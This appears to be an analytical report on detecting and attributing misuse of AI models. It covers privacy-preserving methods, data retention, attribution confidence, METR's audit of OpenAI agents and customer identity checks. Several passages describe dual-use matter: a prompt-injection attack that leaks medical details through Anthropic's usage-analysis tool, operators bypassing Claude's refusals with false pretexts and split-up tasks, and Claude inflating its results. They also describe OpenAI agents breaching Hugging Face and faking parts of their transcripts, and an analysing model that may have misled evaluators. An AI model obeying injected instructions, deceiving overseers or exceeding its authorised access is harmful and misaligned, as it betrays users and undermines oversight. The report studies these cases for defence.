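Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries that are on both their lists without showing each other the rest. For example, if a model provider has three suspicious addresses, a crypto exchange has two, and only one address is on both lists, the companies can identify that address without revealing the others.

1. The companies agree on a hash function and on the number 107. The provider secretly picks 3 and the exchange secretly picks 5.
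2. The provider hashes its addresses, which gives 10, 20 and 30. It raises each to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 107. For example, 10³ = 1,000, which leaves 37. It sends the exchange 37, 82 and 36.
3. The exchange raises these to the power 5, again keeping remainders, and returns 39, 51 and 48 in the same order.
4. The exchange hashes its own addresses, which gives 20 and 50, raises them to the power 5 and sends the provider 58 and 80.
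5. The provider raises these to the power 3 and gets 51 and 5.
6. The number 51 is now on both lists. It is second on the provider's, so the provider knows that the exchange also has its second address.

| Holder | Address | Hash | With the holder's secret | With both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 192.0.2.1 | 10 | 37 | 39 |
| Provider | 198.51.100.7 | 20 | 82 | **51** |
| Provider | 203.0.113.5 | 30 | 36 | 48 |
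| Exchange | 198.51.100.7 | 20 | 58 | **51** |
| Exchange | 203.0.113.9 | 50 | 80 | 5 |

This works because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to 5 and then 3. Real systems use enormous numbers, so neither company can work out the other's secret power. The exchange can't find the address behind 37 by hashing all 4.3 billion addresses, because it doesn't know which power the provider used.

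The exchange still learns that the provider had three addresses, and the provider learns that the exchange had two. The length of a list may be sensitive, since it can show how large an investigation is. *Private Set Intersection (2019)*, a theoretical paper, calls hiding the lengths a challenging problem and leaves it unsolved. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation (2014)* describes a stricter version that reveals only how many entries match. Companies could run that version first and look at the actual addresses only if enough of them matched.

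A dishonest company can also submit addresses it doesn't have. A provider that submitted all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses would learn the exchange's whole list, though the exchange would notice the length of the submission. Ten guesses among a thousand genuine entries would be much harder to notice.

Groups of companies can use a similar method. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection (2025)* uses the example of a programme in which 106 Canadian research and education institutions pool their security logs in readable form. Under the proposed method, each institution would learn only which IP addresses in its own logs also appeared in a minimum number of other institutions' logs. This would hide visitors who contact only one university, but a popular VPN server would probably appear in enough logs to be revealed.

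Private set intersection protects people who aren't on both lists, but it doesn't prevent false alarms about those who are. In its usual form, it also finds only exact matches. Two prompts that differ by one word would be converted to unrelated numbers, so the method suits addresses and card numbers better than prompts, which are often the best evidence.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

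Anthropic has a tool for studying how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. It was called Clio until August 2026 and is now called Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

1. A small model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together and discards groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
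3. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Another model scores each description for privacy and rejects those that might identify someone.

Anthropic's tool Clio can help find coordinated misuse. *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that produced spam to influence search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did. To remove the network, Anthropic had to trace the pattern back to particular accounts. Group summaries can therefore reduce how many conversations employees read at the start of an investigation, but they can't identify an operator.

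*Clio (2024)*, the technical paper on the system, acknowledges that personal details might get through several stages, especially if the stages fail in the same way. Annamalai and colleagues built an attack that gets such details through. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 conversations that resemble the target's, so the group reaches 50 only if the target's conversation joins it. Hidden instructions in the 49 tell the models to keep the medical details and put them in the group's description.

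The attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. The researchers tested it with invented medical conversations on their own copy of the system, and it succeeded less often when they mixed in more conversations. An attacker has to see the descriptions, so publishing them is riskier than keeping them inside the company.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also had outside testers audit the system for a pilot in which three research institutions studied Claude's usage data. The testers couldn't re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an outsider who deliberately submits conversations, although Anthropic reports operators who send millions of them. They argue for methods with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. These normally add random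 noise to the results, which would make small operations harder to find.

### What European law requires

The GDPR applies when a company handles data about someone it could identify. The EU's highest court ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that an IP address can count as such data if the company has a legal way to find out who was using it.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. People who misuse models are unlikely to consent to an investigation, so model providers have to rely mainly on "legitimate interests". To do so, a provider must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the effect on people's rights doesn't outweigh it. The first condition is usually easy to meet because the GDPR names fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests. The other two are harder to meet when a provider uses everyone's data than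 when it uses only a few suspects' data. A provider that suspects 50 accounts can justify comparing their payment details more easily than it can justify keeping every customer's prompts for a year in case they become useful.

Purpose limitation means that a company can't collect data for one reason and then use it for an incompatible one. A provider can probably use billing details to catch fraud on its own service. If it gives them to a competitor, both companies have to assess the purpose again. A list of suspected criminals may be restricted further, since the GDPR lets private companies handle data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law specifically authorises it. National laws differ, so a shared list might be lawful in only some EU countries.

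Sending personal data outside the EU needs its own justification. Companies often use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, but these are hard to use when sending a tip to a foreign police force.

People also have a right to know that a company holds their data, even if it came from somebody else. The company normally has a month to tell them, but can delay if telling them would seriously impair the purpose it holds the data for. This exception clearly covers a live investigation, but it is less clear whether it still applies after the company has closed the case. People can object to the use of their data and ask for a person to review an automated decision that significantly affects them. Losing a chatbot account may not be significant enough, but a freelancer who has lost an account they use for work would have a better argument.

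### When a company acts for the government

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. A model provider can search its own users' accounts, decide that one belongs to a criminal, and report it within the limits of the Stored Communications Act. If the police asked the provider to search for the suspect, a court might treat the provider as a government agent, and the police would need a warrant. Courts ask how far the government encouraged or directed the search and whether the company had its own reasons for searching. The more closely model providers work with agencies, the easier it is for a defendant to argue that a search was the government's.

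Even after a private search, the police may be able to look only at what the company has already looked at, unless they get a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases.

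Model providers increasingly use software to review conversations for misuse. If no employee reads a flagged conversation, users have more privacy from the company, but in some parts of the country the police may need a warrant before they open it.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider can check each request only as it arrives, so misuse that is spread over many requests is very hard to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. A few approved employees can read conversations that its systems have flagged, and each time they do, the access is recorded in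 a log they can't alter.

Anthropic acknowledged that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", in a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Banks, law firms and hospitals have their own duties of confidentiality. On 19 August, OpenAI responded with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), promising to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff see the text. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (2026), Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened a public test on 23 November.

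| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read a flagged conversation | What the model provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Nobody, after the request | Nobody | The result of the filter on each request |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company selling access | Approved reviewers | The flagged text |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud storage | The customer's staff | What the customer reports back |
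| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff | The type and severity of the risk |

Each of these has exceptions. OpenAI, for example, keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse so that it can report them. Anthropic still offers zero retention on its newest models to some eligible customers, as a temporary measure.

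The newer systems should work well when a customer is the victim. If a thief uses a company's API key, the alert goes straight to the company's security staff, and no outsider has to read the company's work.

Alerts sent to the customer work much less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. If the life-sciences platform had received the alerts about itself, it could have ignored them or used them to learn what had given it away. Anthropic would still have seen the results of its real-time filters and could have closed the account, but it would have had little evidence to share with another company. Anthropic presumably guards against this by choosing carefully which customers are eligible.

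Customer-held storage may also prevent comparisons between customers. If the 40 accounts in a pool each hold their own text under their own keys, the software has to read all 40 stores to notice that they send the same prompt. Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can do this. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays with that company. This would make it harder for Anthropic to match a conversation on Bedrock with one on its own service.

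Customers also have to trust that the software does only what the provider says. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, suggests using hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are especially difficult because the provider can't check whether it was wrong about a conversation it has never seen. OpenAI lets customers send it the relevant text to contest a decision, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to clear its name.

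### Arguments for and against keeping data

Privacy advocates argue that once data exists, people will find other uses for it. In the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The order did not affect customers with zero retention. Investigators can correctly reply that a 30-day limit with a log of every access is very different from keeping everything. But the order overrode OpenAI's deletion limit, so a company can promise to delete data only as long as no court orders it to keep that data. Customer-held storage doesn't fully solve this, since a court can order the customer to preserve its copy.

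Advocates also worry about people who have good reasons to hide. A dissident who uses a VPN, a foreign phone number and a new email address looks very much like an operator. Investigators reply that they need more evidence than this to ban someone, and the likelihood ratios for shared addresses support that standard. But the extra evidence usually has to come from prompts, so a provider that wants to avoid banning dissidents on weak technical evidence may have to read more of what dissidents write.

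Investigators' best argument is that operators do far more damage to privacy than investigations do. Reading a few hundred conversations to stop the theft of Mexico's taxpayer records, or GTG-50029's search engine, would be an easy choice. Privacy advocates can accept this and still object to keeping everyone's conversations, because the argument justifies reading a suspect's messages but not storing those of 100 million other people. Investigators reply that they often can't identify suspects until they have compared conversations over weeks. This is true of account pools and split-up tasks, but much less true of a stolen key, because its owner can help.

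A strict retention rule might also make tracing harder by pushing businesses toward open models. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that more companies are looking at open models to keep control of their data. Investigators lose little when a legitimate business runs its own model. But as more businesses do so, the tools for running these models will get better and easier to use, and operators can use them too.

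Readers could judge more easily who is right if providers published how many innocent people their investigations affect. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals and the number of bans it reverses, but many people who lose an account unfairly probably open another instead of appealing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many conversations its staff read or how many of those turned out to be harmless.

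## How certain are published attributions?

Outsiders can't check most attributions because the conversations behind them stay with the model provider. They have to rely on the provider's wording and whatever evidence it chooses to publish.

### What the confidence words mean

Anthropic often attaches low, medium or high confidence to a finding, terms that come from government intelligence work. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of about 55% to 80% and "confidence" for the quality of the evidence behind an estimate. An analyst can think something is likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one doubtful source. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish such a scale for its own reports, so readers can't turn "high confidence" into a number.

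A rating also applies to one claim, not to the whole case. GTG-14010 used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria and recruit informants among people close to Uyghur armed units there. Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without expressing doubt. It had low confidence only in the narrower claim that the actor was a contractor for state security rather than a state security body. Attribution has five levels, from account to sponsor, and a provider may be sure of the first few but guessing at the last.

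A claim made with high confidence is easier to accept when the provider publishes evidence that others can look up. In GTG-24015, Anthropic had high confidence that text written by Claude had appeared in Russian state media. It gave the address of a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly. Anyone can read the post, but only Anthropic can confirm that Claude wrote the text.

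### The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI named the group "Tech and Tariffs" and thought it probably came from China. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

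Some of the group's other requests sounded like police work, such as risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI concluded that the group was likely supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but couldn't establish which institution the users worked for.

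OpenAI also compared the group with "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese influence operation it described in October 2025. One X account had posted both a Trump cartoon made with ChatGPT and images of the Philippine president that accounts in the older operation had shared. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". That seems right, since anyone can copy an image from X. But OpenAI added that the overlap reinforced the impression of a nexus of Chinese activity, which encourages readers to make the connection anyway.

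OpenAI was more willing to make a connection in a case where it was the target. Other X accounts had falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had no logs linking them to the group. It judged that they were likely part of the same network because they repeatedly reposted the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and because accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Repeated behaviour is better evidence than a shared image, but a business that sells fake engagement may use the same accounts for several customers.

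### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic's heading for the "JackPoterz" case is "Russian espionage", but the text is worded more cautiously. It describes the attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Consistent with" means only that the evidence doesn't contradict the theory, and other theories may fit equally well. For example, phishing emails to Ukrainian ministries are consistent with Midnight Blizzard but also with Russia's other intelligence services.

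On 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign it calls CaptiveCrunch. The attackers manipulated traffic on Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues to send guests to phishing pages or malware disguised as updates. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used this method.

Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. It based this on similarities to another part of the group, Storm-2372, including the choice of victims, the way the attackers extracted email and a trick that gets people to enter the attacker's code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page. Microsoft also acknowledged that the campaign resembled an operation by Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Naming this alternative was helpful, but Microsoft didn't explain why it gave more weight to the similarities to Storm-2372.

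Microsoft studied the malware and its control panel, which the attackers had labelled "CloudSync Console". Anthropic saw the operators building and running their tools, including a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc. The similar names make it very likely that both companies were describing the same people. ReliaQuest, a security company that reported on part of the campaign on 23 July, thought the attackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts. Anthropic found they were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The findings may differ because Anthropic could see the attackers' plans, while ReliaQuest could see only some of their victims.

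The link to the SVR has less support. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on its investigation, and Anthropic relies on public reporting that includes Microsoft's, so their conclusions are not independent. The attribution also depends on three judgements: that these operators are Storm-2945, that Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR. If each judgement independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be about a 73% chance that all three were right.

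### GTG-1002 and its critics

Anthropic's best-known attribution concerns a Chinese espionage campaign it stopped in late 2025. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group the company calls GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

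The operators built a framework that used several instances of Claude Code to scan networks, look for weaknesses, test stolen passwords and sort stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for security firms and broke the attacks into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them.

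Anthropic's report calls the operators a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't explain how the company reached that conclusion. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the company as having "high confidence" in the attribution. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

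The infrastructure overlap could be strong evidence, but that depends on how many other people used the same servers, which Anthropic hasn't said. The working hours are much weaker evidence, since office workers across several countries keep the same ones. The holiday narrows the possibilities more, but a single quiet day may have another cause.

Several security specialists complained that they couldn't check or use the findings. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* likewise treats indicators as the main detail missing from the report. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Klein replied that Anthropic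 had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helped those organisations defend themselves, but the public can't tell whether any of them agreed with the attribution.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt, asking why Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they could have used private models and must have known that an American company was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Later cases make their choice look less strange. Anthropic's September report describes Chinese security offices that used Claude for routine paperwork, and OpenAI found a user linked to Chinese law enforcement doing similar work with ChatGPT. The hackers may have cared more about convenience than secrecy.

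No victim or government seems to have published its own evidence for the attribution. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue includes the campaign but calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor, which is a weaker claim. Anthropic's September report refers to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" without mentioning China. Anthropic hasn't announced a change of mind, so this may be loose wording. It did publish indicators for GTG-20006 and many of the other cases in that report.

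Other people's summaries can also make a finding sound more certain than the original report does. CyberScoop's article about GTG-1002 opens by saying Anthropic claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had confirmed only a handful. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the Changsha group's work to two undergraduates, although Anthropic said only that two of the operators were students.

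| Case | What the provider concluded | Evidence it made public | Support from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Likely from China, institution unknown; link to an older operation not established | Language, topics, behaviour of X accounts | X suspended some of the accounts independently |
| GTG-20006 | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Targets, methods, names of malware, indicators | Microsoft, which worked with Anthropic and OpenAI |
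| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | A few reasons given in an interview, no indicators | Nothing public that rests on separate evidence |

The firmest of the three attributions has the least public evidence. It may still be right, since Anthropic may have strong evidence it can't publish, but readers have to take more on trust.

### Reasons for doubt

In most cases, one company holds the logs, interprets them and decides what to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude. It had evidence that the group passed its access to other teams, but couldn't follow those teams. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, although it found in the same investigation that Claude sometimes invents results. It doesn't describe how its staff checked the analysis.

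Providers also have commercial interests. Anthropic has accused seven competitors of distillation, based on metadata, prompts and shared accounts. It took its June accusation against Alibaba to US senators, so it was trying to influence policy as well as warn other companies. OpenAI benefits if the public believes that foreign operators are behind false claims about its data security.

These interests are a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to reject the findings. Both companies publish information that embarrasses them. For example, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had let through many requests from Iranian security units for surveillance software. Such admissions are more believable than accusations against rivals because a company gains little from inventing them.

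#### False clues

Operators can also plant evidence. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put clues in their malware that pointed to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI models make this easier, since anyone can ask one to write code comments in Chinese or draft a memo in the style of an Iranian ministry. Operators also lie to the model, as GTG-1002 did when it claimed to be a security firm.

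Even a rare clue is limited as evidence because someone may have planted it. If a piece of office jargon appears in the prompts of half the operators who work for a certain agency but only one in 1,000 other operators, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. If another one in 50 of those other operators used the jargon to mislead investigators, the ratio would fall to 0.5 ÷ 0.021, or about 24.

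The figures are invented, and planting false clues is probably rarer than that in long agent sessions. An operator would have to keep up the pretence for weeks while doing real work, in conversations they probably didn't expect anyone to read. But operators learn more about what investigators look for from each published report, so these clues may become less reliable.

#### Skill

Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators used to treat an advanced attack as a sign that a government was behind it. In Anthropic's September cases, a lone hacktivist, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and a state-linked espionage group all used agents to attack many victims with similar methods.

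This also weakens part of the case against GTG-1002. In November 2025, Anthropic described the campaign as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and Klein thought it would have taken about ten people without AI. Less than a year later, Anthropic described individuals who could run comparable campaigns. The group also mostly used free software anyone can download. The evidence from infrastructure and targets isn't affected, so the attribution now depends more on it.

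### What the accused say

The replies to the distillation findings mostly don't address the evidence. On 9 September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the warning that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had issued that week. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and lacking in legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

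The Chinese foreign ministry responded to Anthropic's report on 11 September, saying it firmly opposed distorting the facts and smearing China, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

The ministries are right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic says so too. But Anthropic accuses companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, and neither quoted reply discusses the accounts. The American agencies' support also counts for less than it seems to if they relied on evidence from the AI companies, as they may well have done.

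Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading American companies. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.

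A useful denial would be specific. For example, Alibaba could let an auditor compare its training data with the transcripts Anthropic says Alibaba collected. But even an innocent company might refuse to show outsiders its training data, so silence isn't good evidence of guilt.

### Who can check?

Outside researchers can check whatever leaves a public trace, such as the French agency's fake news sites, but published indicators rarely show who was paying for an operation. Occasionally researchers have separate evidence. Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in 2023, based on a company brochure found in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic's investigation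 can't have influenced the brochure, so it is valuable support for the attribution. It shows that S2T sold this kind of system, but not that S2T controlled the account.

Partner companies can search their own logs, as Microsoft could for GTG-20006, so they are best placed to find a mistake in an attribution. But they may have promised to keep what they learn confidential.

Courts can force both sides to produce records and can let the accused challenge them, but this works only if the accused takes part. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 has produced no public judgment on whether Microsoft named the right people. A company accused by an AI provider could also sue for defamation, but it would have to disclose its own records.

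### What METR could check at OpenAI

Providers can also let independent evaluators read their records. The fullest public example is an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, after agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, in July 2026. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking abilities, and no malicious customer was involved.

At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had all the information about the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had records of what the agents did on its machines but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was meanwhile investigating its agents for a different reason.

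According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The match was strong because the credentials were secret and appeared in both companies' records. The next day, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

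Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected some details of what it had said about other organisations' part in the incident. An unknown party had set up a testing system and labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing project. The label was poor evidence of who ran the system, which had a feature that the real CyberGym lacks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about how the agents behaved, since OpenAI had already accepted responsibility. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

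METR matched the two to find out how complete they were. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator could test a cluster of accounts similarly, by drawing some at random and checking whether each one shares the evidence that is supposed to link it to the rest.

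But METR depended on OpenAI for its data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen more broadly, some of which were also in the first set. METR's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's internal investigation. Both main sources came from OpenAI, so METR did not check them against the victim's logs, which Hugging Face and OpenAI had done themselves.

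Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and some of the agents' communication took place elsewhere. Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, usually as experiments. METR found no sign of larger changes but couldn't rule them out.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

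OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of METR's scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis. It acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outsiders had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its findings.

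Checking an attribution like that of GTG-1002 would be harder, because the evaluator would need customers' IP addresses, payment records and conversations, and partners may have shared some of the evidence in confidence. However, the evaluator could answer a few narrow questions without publishing any of this evidence, such as whether the overlap with earlier Chinese hackers exists and how many unrelated customers used the same servers. The provider would also have to let the evaluator say so if the evidence was weaker than the provider had claimed.

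## Would identifying customers and agents help?

Attributions would be easier to make and check if accounts were tied to reliable names. Some proposals would have model providers and cloud hosts verify their customers' identities, and others would give AI agents identification that websites, shops and banks could check. The cases in the threat reports are a fair test of both, because operators have already got around similar checks.

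### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic can now require a customer to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country where it doesn't offer its models. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through the API. It accepts one person's identity document for only one organisation every 90 days.

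A typical online check compares a photo of a passport or identity card with a live picture of the customer's face. If it works, the provider knows that the person on the document was in front of a camera that day, but not who is typing the prompts a week later.

Even so, a verified name is more than most providers have now. In the invented trail through four companies, the police did not learn until day 55 that the account was under a false name. With a verified name, they would have had somebody to interview. That person might only have rented out their identity, but they would probably know something about who paid them.

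Limiting how often a document can be reused also makes account pools more expensive. Suppose a rented identity costs $20. The person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts would have needed 29 willing people and $580. If Alibaba's second main pool was as large as its first, the company would have needed about 10,000 identities, costing $200,000, or a little over a tenth of a cent for each of its 151 million exchanges with Claude. Identity checks would be a nuisance to a large company and might well stop an individual.

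Identity checks don't stop attackers from using stolen API keys. GTG-50029's month of attacks on political parties would have gone ahead unchanged even if every key's owner had proved their identity. Stolen log-ins cause the same problem. By Anthropic's account, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft log-in tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A token shows that somebody has already signed in, so whoever holds it can often get in without signing in again. GTG-20006 registered its own devices in victims' systems, which would then have treated them as staff computers.

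Operators can also obtain other people's identity data. GTG-20006 took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, though Anthropic doesn't say that anyone used them to open accounts. A live face check should stop a thief who has only the records, but it wouldn't stop GTG-50020, whose fake verification pages got the real person to appear on camera.

Proxy services are harder to deal with, because the provider's customer is the proxy service rather than the end user. Identity checks might have exposed the dating-app studio's employees who held Claude accounts directly, but most of the studio's traffic came through resellers. Identifying the studio behind that traffic would have required the resellers to check their own customers and share the results, and a business that exists to get around a regional ban is unlikely to do that. Providers have more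 influence over their authorised partners. The life-sciences platform kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, and Anthropic could make identifying end users a condition of those contracts.

### Rules for cloud hosts

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. This is usually called a know-your-customer rule, after the checks that banks carry out. The proposal would also have let the department restrict dealings with particular foreign customers or countries. It didn't cover domain registration.

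The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and doesn't seem to have issued a final version. The proposed duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks relied on a 2021 order, so the department could still finalize them.

The rule would have helped in some of the published cases. For example, the Russian drone developers rented virtual servers, and an American host would have had to check who they were. But operators can rent from a host in another country. Attackers can also create new cloud keys inside a victim's account, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, and act under the victim's verified name.

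#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since then, the US government has added customer checks to its export rules for advanced AI chips. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January allows some chip sales to China only if the recipient runs "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the department had held since 2009 that export controls didn't cover providing computing power over a network. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The department's export control bureau said the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

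An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes a passage that requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns or controls them.

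The rule requires checks on where a corporate customer's owners are based, but these wouldn't reveal which employee, or which customer of that company, was using the machine.

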